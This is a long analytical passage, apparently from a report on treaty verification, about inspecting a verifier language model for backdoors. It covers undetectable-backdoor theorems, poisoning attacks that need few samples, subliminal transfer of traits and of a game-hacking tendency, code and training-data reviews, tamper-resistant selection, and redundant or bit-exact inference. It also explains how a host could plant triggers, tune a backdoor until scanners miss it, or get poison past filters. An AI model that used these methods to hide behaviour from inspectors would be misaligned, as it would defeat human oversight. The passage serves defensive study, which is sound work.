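Their model is a classifier that gives one of two answers, much like a verifier model that answers "true" or "false". An honest developer trains a classifier h, while a dishonest one produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can reverse h̃'s answer on any input by changing the input slightly.

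The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test D treats the two classifiers almost alike:

|Pr[D accepts h] − Pr[D accepts h̃]| is negligible

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than the inverse of any fixed power of that size. Black-box undetectability means that the difference is negligible for every efficient test that can only query the classifier. White-box undetectability extends this to efficient tests that receive the classifier's full description, including every weight.

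If one-way functions exist, a dishonest developer can take the model produced by any training procedure and add a backdoor that no feasible number of queries will reveal. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes they exist. This theorem is the basis for the earlier warning about queries.

The theorem also implies that an inspector who has the weights but not the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. A trigger search can therefore fail however good the search program is. The inspector might still notice that the model contains something extra, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the backdoor from somebody who reads the model. Such a backdoor can also survive further training, which is another reason not to rely on retraining to remove it.

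The stronger, white-box result covers models based on random Fourier features. In these fairly simple models, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the output layer learns. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, a developer can give such a model a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even one with access to all the weights and training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result, under a different assumption, for networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

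The developer can plant the backdoor by controlling only the random numbers. The model may therefore have a backdoor even if the developer proves that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data.

### Whether the theorems cover ordinary language models

The white-box theorem does not cover a language model trained in the usual way, because such training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

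*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends white-box undetectability to any training procedure, provided the developer obfuscates the network afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. For language models, the result also requires a way to hide a code in ordinary-looking text. The paper describes its constructions as purely theoretical, and obfuscation of the required strength is still far from practical.

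A treaty could avoid this case by banning obfuscated models. An obfuscated network would look nothing like the public base model, so comparing the weights would expose it immediately. The host might innocently ask for obfuscation to protect training data, but the inspector should refuse.

Several results from 2026 come closer to the models that people use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers networks with many layers. Its honest and backdoored models are so alike that even an inspector with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. A developer with the key can take any input and find a different one that the network treats as almost the same, so a log with a violation might pass for a compliant one. The theorem requires a random first layer that training never changes, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink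 differences too much, and inputs made of whole numbers in a limited range. Text can meet the last condition, but an ordinary language model doesn't meet the first, and its training doesn't enforce the second.

Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 result for random Fourier features. An outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as the developer's inputs do. The backdoor remains undetectable, but it gives the developer no advantage over outsiders.

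Choudhary and colleagues claim a white-box guarantee for ordinary pretrained image classifiers, but only relative to a copy of the model with random noise added. For language models, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on a backdoor that nobody can feasibly trigger without the key, even with access to the weights, though an inspection might still reveal it.

In September 2026, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues built the 2022 backdoor with ordinary scientific software (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*). Collins works at a laboratory of the US National Security Agency. The backdoor's key reversed 87% of the model's answers, and over 99% after the team changed one setting, while a random key did no better than chance. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate, compared with 68.4% for a clean one, and none of six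 statistical tests found a difference between the two.

This shows that the backdoor is easy to build, but it is weak evidence that nobody could detect it. The team checked the tests by running them on two clean models and again found no difference, so it isn't clear what the tests would have caught. The models were also tiny, with at most 128 input values, and the team does not claim that the underlying problem is hard at that size. The team also notes that repeated use of one key could leave a pattern in stored inputs. That would help a company that keeps its users' inputs, but in the sealed room only the model reads the logs.

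Therefore, no theorem rules out reliably inspecting the model in the illustration if its developers trained it in the ordinary way and nobody obfuscated it. However, nobody has a reliable method for inspecting it.

### What each side can conclude

If the inspector adapted the model, the host can use the weights to improve on its dummy-log leakage test. It can use gradients to measure how strongly each token of a log influences the choice of answer. An invented encryption key in a dummy log should have almost no influence. If it has more, the host has found a leak or at least a fault. The host still can't rule out a leak that begins only when some other signal appears in the real logs, but the 80-bit limit holds even if the inspection misses it.

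An inspector that receives a model adapted by the host cannot rely on such a limit. If it finds a trigger, though, it has strong evidence, because it can give the text to the host and both can insert it in a log and see the model's answer change. The host may call the trigger a natural weakness, but the inspector can still refuse the model.

A clean result is much weaker evidence. Microsoft's scanner missed five of 41 backdoored models, or 12%. An inspector who thought a backdoor was 50% likely could lower its estimate to about 11% after a clean scan, but only if the host's backdoor resembled the ones in the test. The host can run every published scanner on its model before handing it over, and keep changing the backdoor until none of them finds it. The inspector can respond by developing its own scanners and keeping them secret, which is possible if it examines the weights on its own machines.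 Neither side could then calculate how likely the inspection was to succeed. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting government AI systems from backdoors, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) call both black-box and white-box auditing significantly underdeveloped and accept that certainty may never be possible.

Goldwasser and colleagues and Choudhary and colleagues recommend work on neutralising backdoors without having to find them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method that adds random noise to the input and averages the answers, which works if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor. For training logs, the program suggested earlier as a defence against hidden instructions would similarly neutralise a trigger in a job name, because it replaces job names with serial numbers. It could also shuffle the entries, using random numbers supplied by both sides. A trigger in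 the chip counts or running times would remain, because the model needs those numbers to judge compliance.

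## Reviewing the source code and training data

If the host planted a backdoor in its model, it probably did so through the training data, perhaps with a few hundred mislabelled logs that share a job name. An inspector may recognise those logs more easily than a faint pattern among billions of weights, so reviewing the data might reveal a backdoor that no scanner can find in the weights.

The inspector can ask to see everything that went into the model and the software around it. These materials show what the supplier meant the model to do, so reviewing them can reveal a disagreement about what it should do before anyone tests it.

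### What there is to review

| Material | What a fault in it could do | Can people read all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Add undeclared data or give some examples extra weight | Yes, except for the libraries it uses |
| Training data | Teach the model a backdoor | Only if there is little of it |
| Labels, and the rules for assigning them | Teach the model that some violations are compliant | The rules, yes |
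| System prompt, the standing instructions the model gets with every question | Supply a trigger, or tell the model to ignore certain jobs | Yes |
| Document-handling tools | Leave out part of a log | Yes |
| Output gate | Let through more than the four agreed answers | Yes |
| Build process, which turns source code into running programs | Produce a program that differs from the reviewed code | Partly |

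Apart from the data, most of the material to review is short. If the training code, tools and gate come to 10,000 lines, an expert who reads 200 lines an hour would finish in 50 hours, and each side could send several experts. The software libraries they depend on run to millions of lines, so the two states would have to use public versions and compare hashes, as they do with the base model.

A small fault in the short programs can do as much damage as a backdoor. If the tool that opens files stops reading each log after 100,000 tokens, even a model without a backdoor will answer "true" without checking the jobs listed after that point. The system prompt also needs checking. Banerjee and Aarne point out that it could contain the password for a backdoor in the model, and the prompt and the weights might each look harmless when inspected separately.

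If the inspector supplied the model, the host will concentrate on the gate, the signing program and anything else that sends data out of the room. If the host supplied it, the inspector will care most about the training data and labels.

The labelling rules deserve an especially close reading because they define when several small jobs count as one large run. If the host's rules say that jobs in different buildings never count as one run, the model will learn to approve a run split between two buildings. The inspector might never think to test that case, but would see the problem within minutes of opening the rules. The host may have written the rules in good faith, in which case the two governments would need to settle a disagreement about the treaty.

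Checking that the labels follow the rules is harder. A short program can recompute the label for each single oversized run from its chip count and running time, but a person has to judge split runs.

### Code review at the Huawei centre

Britain has published unusually detailed records of a code review between parties that did not trust each other. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker, opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Oxfordshire in 2010 under an agreement with the British government. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers, which typically took six months to obtain. When the centre moved to a new building in 2018, British officials approved the site's security, and Huawei's headquarters approved it to hold all the company's source code. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre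 (NCSC) chaired an oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

The HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that the centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018 and had evaluated 39 products that year. The staff found several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, many of them serious. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) said the number rose significantly in 2019, which the NCSC attributed to the team's growing skill and to some badly written components.

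Finding faults was easier than deciding what they meant. In the code for a mobile base station component that handled outside traffic, the reviewers counted over 5,000 calls to safe versions of a memory-copying function and over 600 to unsafe ones. They also found lines that redefined safe functions as unsafe ones, so anyone reading the rest of the code would see the safe name and assume the call was safe. The board said that this made an auditor's job "exceptionally hard" and that some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. Even so, the NCSC did not believe that the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

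That judgement may well be right, but an attacker can exploit an accidental hole as easily as a deliberate one. Reviewers of a verifier model would also find it hard to tell whether a flaw was deliberate. But the gate and tools do very little, so reviewers can demand simple code and refuse to approve any program they can't follow. The NCSC had less freedom because the equipment was already in British networks. It told Huawei to rewrite one especially poor set of programs in full, but Huawei had not yet done so, according to the board's 2020 report.

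Changes to the product created more work. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station because the versions in use at four British operators differed so much. American trade sanctions delayed some of the centre's analysis tools and led Huawei to replace American components, so the reviewers had new hardware to study. Two states could avoid some of this by agreeing on one version of the verifier model's software and stocking the tools beforehand.

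*Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports that the centre's 39 staff produced 24 product evaluations, five broader studies of operators' networks and one report on software quality during the year. The pandemic had reduced the number of people allowed in the building, and staff could do the core work only there. After a decade of reviews, the board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020.

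### The reading load

The centre's staff could not have read all of Huawei's code unaided, and relied on scanning tools. Training data can be far larger.

Suppose the host adapted the model on 40,000 documents, as many as some of the AuditBench models were trained on, and each was about 330 tokens, or half a page. At one minute per document, one person would need about 667 hours, or 17 working weeks, to read them all, and ten people could do it in under two weeks. At the same speed, a training log of 100,000 tokens would take five hours, so 40,000 of them would take one person 200,000 hours, or 100 years of work.

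The inspector couldn't read all the data used to pretrain the base model. Meta says it pretrained Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the right size, on about 15 trillion tokens. Reading that at 20,000 tokens an hour would take 750 million hours, or more than 9,000 years for a team as large as the Huawei centre's. The inspector probably couldn't get the data anyway, because most companies that publish weights keep their training data private.

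### How few documents can plant a backdoor

The inspector cannot safely ignore most of the training data, because a backdoor does not need a large share of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned samples needed stays nearly the same as models and their training data grow. Researchers had previously assumed that a backdoor needed a large share of the data, so larger models, which train on more data, would be harder to sabotage. The researchers on the 2025 paper were from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

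Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

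The result was similar for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The team also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what the host does in the illustration. They trained a Llama model with eight billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. Without the trigger, the model refused harmful requests, and it was about as capable in general as a model fine-tuned on clean data.

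These backdoors were simple, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Approving a log that contains a certain job name seems about as simple as switching languages, but nobody has tested it. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and the earlier research they cite is inconclusive. A backdoor in the base model might therefore fade before or during the host's adaptation, but the inspector can't rely on that.

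The person who plants the documents need not work for the developer. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of one widely used public training set. That is over a thousand times the share that sufficed in the largest models. Banerjee and Aarne describe a case outside the laboratory, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on that text, and users could then get around its safeguards. A state could do the same to a popular open-weight model and wait for the other side to propose it as the base for the verifier.

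### Sampling and filters

A reviewer who can't read everything can read a random sample. The 3/n rule from the query tests also applies here. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of k poisoned documents, the reviewer has to read about 3/k of the set. With 250 poisoned documents, that is about 1.2% of the data, whatever its size. For the 40,000 short documents, the sample is 480 documents, or a day's work. If 100 poisoned examples are enough, as in one earlier fine-tuning experiment that Souly and colleagues mention, the sample is 1,200 documents and takes 20 hours.

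An automated filter scans everything and flags whatever looks suspicious. The table compares the human work for the two data sets. The last row applies if the filter wrongly flags one in every 1,000 innocent documents and people check each false alarm.

| Task | 40,000 short documents | 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 667 hours | 750 million hours |
| Read a sample with a 95% chance of including one of 250 poisoned documents | 8 hours | 9 million hours |
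| Check the filter's false alarms | 40 minutes | 750,000 hours |

The inspector can therefore review the host's adaptation data in several ways at once, at least if the documents are short. For the pretraining data, checking the false alarms alone would take one person 375 years. A developer could delete the flagged documents without reading them, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that discarding so much harmless text makes the model less capable.

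Sampling also requires the reader to recognise a poisoned document. An oversized run labelled "compliant" may look like a clerical error. If 1% of the 40,000 documents are mislabelled by accident, there are 400 such errors, and the reader has to notice that some of the mislabelled documents share a job name. It would be better to collect all the wrong labels that a program can find and then look for anything they have in common. Searching for poison is easier in a verifier model's data than in a chatbot's because the inspector knows which behaviour it fears. Banerjee and Aarne consider such a targeted search more tractable than looking for poison in general, but still list it as an open problem.

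Filters miss whatever their designers did not foresee. Even a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents lets 250 through if the attacker plants 250,000. At the average length in the poisoning study, the 250,000 documents would total 420 million tokens, or 0.003% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. An attacker who knows how the filter works can get more through by writing documents that pass it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer that got past defences even when the defender knew exactly what the attack was meant to achieve. Souly and colleagues mention another attack in which the model learned a secret response that never appeared in its training data, so searching the data for the trigger or the response would have found neither.

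The inspector should keep its filters secret and run them on its own copy of the data. Both sides can also measure how good the review is by planting known bad samples. Banerjee and Aarne recommend this to check that a filter still catches them, and the same test works on human reviewers. The inspector could add 250 poisoned logs to a copy of the data without telling its reviewers which ones they are. If the reviewers find none of them, their clean report on the host's data is very little evidence that the data is clean.

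### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

All these methods rely on a poisoned document containing something wrong. But *Subliminal Learning* (2025), by Cloud and colleagues, showed that a language model can pass a trait to another model through data with no apparent connection to the trait.

The experiment has a "teacher" and a "student", which start as the same model. The researchers give the teacher a trait, such as a preference for owls, and have it generate something unrelated, such as lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and train the student on the rest. The student then outputs "owl" more often when asked for its favourite animal than a control model trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

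van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They trained each student on 10,000 of the teacher's answers and added actors and politicians to the list of preferences. In the most extreme case, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control.

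The effect was stronger for politicians than for animals, and weaker when the data consisted of chess moves. Some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite. Ministral 8B, a European model, showed almost no effect, and the researchers don't know why. The effect grew stronger when the teacher could use only single digits, although the researchers had expected it to weaken because single digits leave less room to hide anything. A strict format for the training data may therefore be no defence.

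A simple classifier trained to tell the number lists of the teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones scored an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. A more powerful detector might have done better, but a person reading the lists could not have told them apart.

Later experiments transferred traits that would matter more in a verifier model than a fondness for pandas. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student picked up a backdoor from its teacher's number sequences. The sequences contained neither the names nor the French involved in the backdoor, so a search for them would have found nothing. In another test, students trained only on numbers from a teacher that cheated at games tried to hack the game in 58.3% of episodes. The students never matched their teachers' performance, and one skill transferred only when training used the probabilities the teacher assigned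 to each possible token, not just its text.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and student shared a base model. This requirement would protect the inspector if the base model were secret, but in the illustration anyone can download it. The host could put a backdoor in one copy, have that copy write the 40,000 training documents, and train the verifier model on them. The inspector might read every document, find every label correct and still receive a model with a backdoor. The experiments suggest this is possible, but nobody has tried it with training logs.

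Adapting the model on invented logs, as advised earlier, protects the host by keeping traces of real logs out of the weights, but the inspector needs to know what generated the invented ones. Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record which model generated each piece of artificial data and to take special care with anything written by the model being trained. A treaty could go further and require an ordinary program to generate the logs, using random numbers from both sides. If the logs need natural language, a model from a different family could write it while both sides watch.

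Other defences are at an early stage. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect is fragile and can disappear if the model's system prompt changes between training and testing. It also cites methods for finding the part of a data set that carries a trait, but the existing ways to prevent a transfer require the developer to know the trait in advance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* looks for the trait in the changes to the student's weights, without using the training data. This is a reason to inspect the weights even when the data has been reviewed.

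### Searching OpenAI's training data

The best-documented search of a large training set comes from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other newspapers sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered to let the newspapers search the data instead of searching it for them.

The two sides took months to agree on the terms, and the newspapers began their search in October 2024. OpenAI loaded several hundred terabytes of text onto a system it had built for the search and controlled. By 1 November, the newspapers' lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days on it. They told the court that they had found millions of their works but were far from finished, and that nearly a dozen disruptions had occurred in the first week. They also complained that OpenAI had stopped some of their searches and refused or delayed some of the software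 they requested. OpenAI replied that badly formed searches had overwhelmed the system and that some of the requested software did not exist.

A filing later that month said that the newspapers' teams had spent over 150 hours searching and that OpenAI engineers had accidentally erased some of the evidence the teams had gathered (*OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit*, 2024). The lawsuit was still going on in autumn 2026, when OpenAI listed new court orders on *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page that gives the company's side.

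In a parallel case in California, a group of authors accepted stricter physical conditions. The agreement, quoted in Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), required reviewers to go to OpenAI's San Francisco office, show identification, sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement, and use a computer with no network connection. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted the terms. Futurism adds that reviewers could not bring their own electronics, and calls the review the first time OpenAI had let outsiders see its training data.

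A host state would probably want similar conditions, but they are worse for an inspector than for a copyright lawyer. The newspapers had the full text of their articles and could search for exact matches. The inspector doesn't know the trigger, so it has to run exploratory searches with its own software, and a host that controls the computer can watch all of them. OpenAI offered to run some of the newspapers' searches itself, which was a reasonable way to save time. If a host made the same offer under a treaty, the inspector would have to tell the host what it suspected and then trust the results.

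A judge could order OpenAI to cooperate with the newspapers, but two governments would have to settle such complaints themselves. The treaty should therefore specify what software and computing power the inspector gets and what happens if a search fails. It should also give the inspector a safe place to store its results. The host could avoid most of the dispute over the adaptation data by giving the inspector a copy, at least if the logs in it are invented.

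### Whether the reviewed materials produced the model

OpenAI had promised the newspapers the data that it could find "after a reasonable search", but they had no independent way to check that this was everything. An inspector has a worse version of the same problem, because a host with something to hide can show it 40,000 clean documents and train the model on those plus 250 others.

The Huawei centre had this problem with ordinary software. Its reviewers had source code, but British networks ran the compiled programs that Huawei shipped from China. The centre had to compile the source itself and show that the result was equivalent to the shipped version. Its first attempt, in 2011, failed because a Huawei team had been sending it only part of the code. Britain appears to have received the full code only since 2017.

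Even with the full source code, the centre could not easily confirm that it was reviewing the right code. Some of Huawei's build tools gave different results from the same source. The build machines still held files from earlier jobs, and the centre could not easily recreate many of these machines. By the end of 2019 it had matched eight builds, each through a special project instead of Huawei's normal process. The oversight board added that a match shows only that the reviewers read the right code, not that the code is secure.

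Matching training materials to weights is harder still, because random choices and small rounding differences can change the result of training even if nobody has cheated. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who can't reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play. Hashing the data doesn't solve this, because a hash can't show that anyone trained on the file. Without a link to the weights, a clean review shows only that the host can produce clean data, which may not be the data it used to train the model.

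Two methods could link the reviewed code and data to the verifier model's weights. In a proof of training data, the developer keeps records that let the other side check whether the declared data and code produced the weights. In joint retraining, both sides together run the reviewed code on the reviewed data and use the resulting model.

Joint retraining looks practical for the adaptation, which uses little data, as long as both sides contribute to the random numbers. It isn't practical for the base model, which was trained on 15 trillion tokens. The states could instead choose a base model with a published history, such as one from the Pythia family, which comes with its code and the weights saved at many points during training. Souly and colleagues used those saved weights to resume training from the middle in some of their experiments. But the Pythia model they used has 6.9 billion weights,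 a tenth as many as the model in the illustration, and may be too weak to judge the logs.

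## Keeping the inspected model and the model in use the same

What the host and inspector learn by inspecting a model applies only to the copy they inspected. If somebody changes the weights or the surrounding software before the first visit, both sides will have learned nothing about the model in the sealed room.

Either side could tamper with the equipment while inspecting it alone, so each wants to be the last to do such an inspection. For warhead detectors, MacArthur and colleagues describe a procedure that both sides could accept even though only one can be last.

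### The Los Alamos procedure

The procedure, proposed at Los Alamos in 2012, relies on making several copies of the detector.

1. The two sides design the detector together and collaborate as much as possible on building and testing it. Each keeps an identical "gold copy" for reference.
2. The host certifies several copies.
3. The inspector picks one copy at random for the visit and one or more others to take home. Any that remain go into storage as spares, under seals from both sides.
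4. The inspector examines its copies at home, where it can run any test it likes.
5. Both sides test the selected detector together in the host's facility.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host is the last to have private access to the detector in use, but it doesn't know beforehand which copy will be selected. The host must guard the copies between certification and the visit, and the inspector must watch the selected copy as soon as it is selected.

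Suppose there are N copies, the host has tampered with t of them, and the inspector uses one and takes m home. If the examination at home always recognises tampering, the host succeeds only when the detector in use is a tampered one and all the copies taken home are clean:

P(success) = (t / N) × C(N − t, m) / C(N − 1, m)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The table gives results for ten copies, three of which the inspector takes home.

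| Copies the host tampered with | Inspector takes home a tampered copy | Tampered copy goes into use undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by tampering with two copies, and even then it is four times as likely to be caught as to succeed. More copies would improve the inspector's odds, but MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and that its practical side is not well understood. Joint development has also been only partly demonstrated, in a project on a Russian detector called AVNG.

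The procedure is much weaker against a flaw in the shared design, because the simplest examination at home is to check that the detector matches its documentation, and every copy of a flawed design passes that check. MacArthur and colleagues also assume that both governments are committed to the agreement, but a host that plans to hide an oversized training run is not committed to it.

### Applying it to a model

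Model weights can be copied exactly, so the host and inspector can both examine the model on their own premises at the same time. This mostly removes the last-access problem for the weights. On installation day, each side uses its own reader to hash the file on the disk that will go into the sealed room. If both hashes match the agreed one, it doesn't matter who had the disk last.

The supplier can't get around this by preparing a harmless model and a rigged one with the same hash. For a sound 256-bit hash, finding such a pair would take about 2^128 attempts.

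The two sides still need random selection for the servers, disks and output gate because these are physical objects. It would be sensible to certify several complete servers and let the inspector choose among them.

None of this helps against a backdoor in the agreed weights, because every copy contains it and every hash matches.

### What to fix besides the weights

The same weights can behave differently if the system running them changes. *DiFR* (2025), which proposes a way to check how a model is being run, mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the software from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug substantially degraded the model's performance and went undetected for weeks. A saboteur could introduce a similar fault without changing the weights.

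The two governments should also inspect the model in the exact numerical format in which it will run. Engineers often round a model's numbers to make it faster or easier to check, and rounding can change its output. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, converted a small language model, TinyLlama, to whole-number arithmetic, and at first it produced nonsense because the conversion tool had limited the values passed from layer to layer to 12 bits. Keeping about 24 bits restored the model's agreement with the original.

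Lim and Yong also say that a register of approved models has to record more than the main weights, including the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the rule for choosing each token and the version of the software that runs the model. For a verifier model, the two sides would add the system prompt, the document-handling tools and the output gate. They could hash each item and sign a single list of the hashes.

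If the model chooses its tokens with some randomness, a random seed determines which ones it chooses. If the model wrongly answers "true" about a certain violation 10% of the time, a host with its own copy could try 50 seeds in private and have a 99.5% chance of finding one that gives that answer. So the host must not choose the seed, and nobody should know it before the host has committed itself to the logs. Each side could contribute a random number, exchanging hashes of the numbers first so that neither can change its own after seeing the other's. Making the model always choose the most likely token would be simpler, because it removes the need for a seed.

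### Why an update reopens the inspection

After an update, the model's new hash doesn't show how much the model changed. Even a small, routine update, such as one that teaches the model a new log format, could plant a backdoor, since 250 documents were enough to do so in the poisoning experiments. Whoever trained the update also becomes the last party to have had sole control of the model, so the other side has to start its checks again.

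Changes outside the weights may need less work. If the two sides replace only the output gate, they can review the new gate and keep their findings about the weights. A new system prompt is more serious because it could contain a trigger, so they should at least repeat the query tests with the new prompt.

Hardware will also need replacing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study of how states could check each other's AI activities, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect inspectors to return when the host wants to update equipment or replace failed parts. Spares that both sides have already approved and sealed would make some of these visits unnecessary.

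The two governments could avoid all this by never changing anything, but a model that stays the same for five years gives the host five years to find text that fools it. As a partial remedy, Cankaya suggests requiring the host to keep its old records while the inspector holds their hashes, so that newer software can read the same records later. A host that hides a violation from today's model then has to guess what a future one will detect. The later readings would have to count towards the treaty's lifetime limit on leakage.

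### Relying on the chip

A correct hash for the model on disk doesn't prove that the computer is running that model. The computer might load another model from hidden memory, or run the agreed model and then change its answer.

The cheapest way to check that the model in use is the one that was inspected is attestation, the signed statement from the processor that Rowstron's design relies on. The processor signs with a private key built into the chip. Anybody who extracts the key can sign a false statement, so each government has to trust the company that made the chip and its defences against the other government.

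Harack and colleagues think that attestation should work well if nobody has compromised the key, but they don't assume this between states. They point out that Nvidia's version for its Hopper chips isn't meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks, which is a serious weakness when the chip is in the host's own building.

Cankaya is more pessimistic. He cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by altering only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. The sabotage was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Attestation costs little and is worth having as an extra obstacle, but letting a treaty depend on it would be unwise.

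### Running the model on several machines

Cankaya would instead put at least three separate computers in the room: one that the host trusts, one that the inspector trusts and one that a third party trusts. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible.

1. Fibre splitters send the same logs and question to all three.
2. Each computer runs the agreed model.
3. The system compares their answers before anything leaves the room.
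4. If all three agree, both sides receive the answer. If they don't, nothing comes out and an investigation begins.

If the host secretly runs a more lenient model, its machine will output "true" where the inspector's outputs "false". If the inspector rigs its own machine to send secrets in code, that machine's output will also differ from the host's. Neither side has to trust the other's computer, but the method fails if one attack works on all three computers. Aircraft and railways already use redundant computers, though mainly to survive accidental faults. Cankaya's design is still a working draft, and he wants engineers to build and attack it.

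A host that expects a "false" can also make its own machine disagree on purpose. This blocks the incriminating answer, so the treaty can't treat a mismatch as a harmless technical problem. (Deliberate mismatches can leak information too, as discussed earlier.)

Only a few companies make the most capable AI chips, so a government may have to use some that it doesn't trust. Cankaya proposes putting these chips under the control of a small device that the government does trust. The device gives the chips the inputs of a calculation but not the result the other side claims, so rigged chips can't simply copy that result.

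That works for long results, such as a list of thousands of activations. It does little for a verdict, because chips rigged by the host could return "true", the answer the host wants, without processing the claim. The machines should therefore compare hashes of everything the model wrote before it answered. To pass, the rigged chips would have to produce the same false reasoning as the host's machine, word for word. These hashes would stay inside the room.

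### Getting different machines to agree

This works only if machines that run the same model correctly on the same input give identical results, and with language models they often don't. Computers usually store a model's numbers with limited precision and round after each step, so the order of additions can change the total. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. AI chips split long sums among many small processors, and the order of additions depends on the chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles at once.

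Such differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and so change all the text after it. *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference* (2026) notes that outputs can diverge across hardware and software even when the model always picks the most likely token. If this changed only one answer in 50, a session with 40 questions would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm.

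One solution is to reproduce the rounding exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, imitated several Nvidia chips in software and got results that matched bit for bit, without the same hardware. Anyone repeating the calculation must know the type of chip, the weights in their final format, the software versions, how the work was divided and how many requests ran together. The treaty can fix all of these in advance for the sealed room. Each side could then imitate the agreed chip on its own processors. Cankaya calls his program a proof of concept that he hasn't optimised for speed.

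The alternative is to use whole numbers throughout, because integer sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports identical results from a language model on two families of chip, ARM and x86-64. Converting a model to integers makes it somewhat less accurate and produces a new model, so the conversion has to happen before the inspection.

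Approximate comparison is easier. The statistical check in *DiFR* detects weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly from only 300 tokens of output, so it would catch a crude substitution. But Cankaya warns that an adversary could hide things within any tolerance, and a backdoor might not change the output at all until its trigger appears.

### Why the machines can share a backdoor

If the agreed weights contain a backdoor, all three computers will output "true" when the trigger appears. Because the outputs match, the system will release a false verdict. Comparing outputs shows that the computers ran the agreed model, but not whether that model has a backdoor. Cankaya lists detecting backdoors as an open problem for his design.

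Each side could instead install a model that it developed separately, so that a backdoor planted by the host would be in only one of them. But ordinary errors would often make the two models disagree. If each gets 5% of the true-or-false questions wrong, independently of the other, they will disagree on 9.5% of them, or nearly four in a session of 40. If every disagreement led to a closer inspection, the host would face several at each visit even if it had done nothing wrong. This might be acceptable for a few important questions, but not for all 40.

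### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof could show that the agreed model produced the answer without anyone having to trust the machine that ran it. Running a language model is a long series of exact calculations, which a proof can cover, though cryptography cannot easily prove that a log complies with a treaty. The host publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash, runs the model on its own computers and sends the inspector a proof with each answer. Cankaya would switch from parallel machines to proofs if the technology matures, because no device from the inspector would have to handle the logs.

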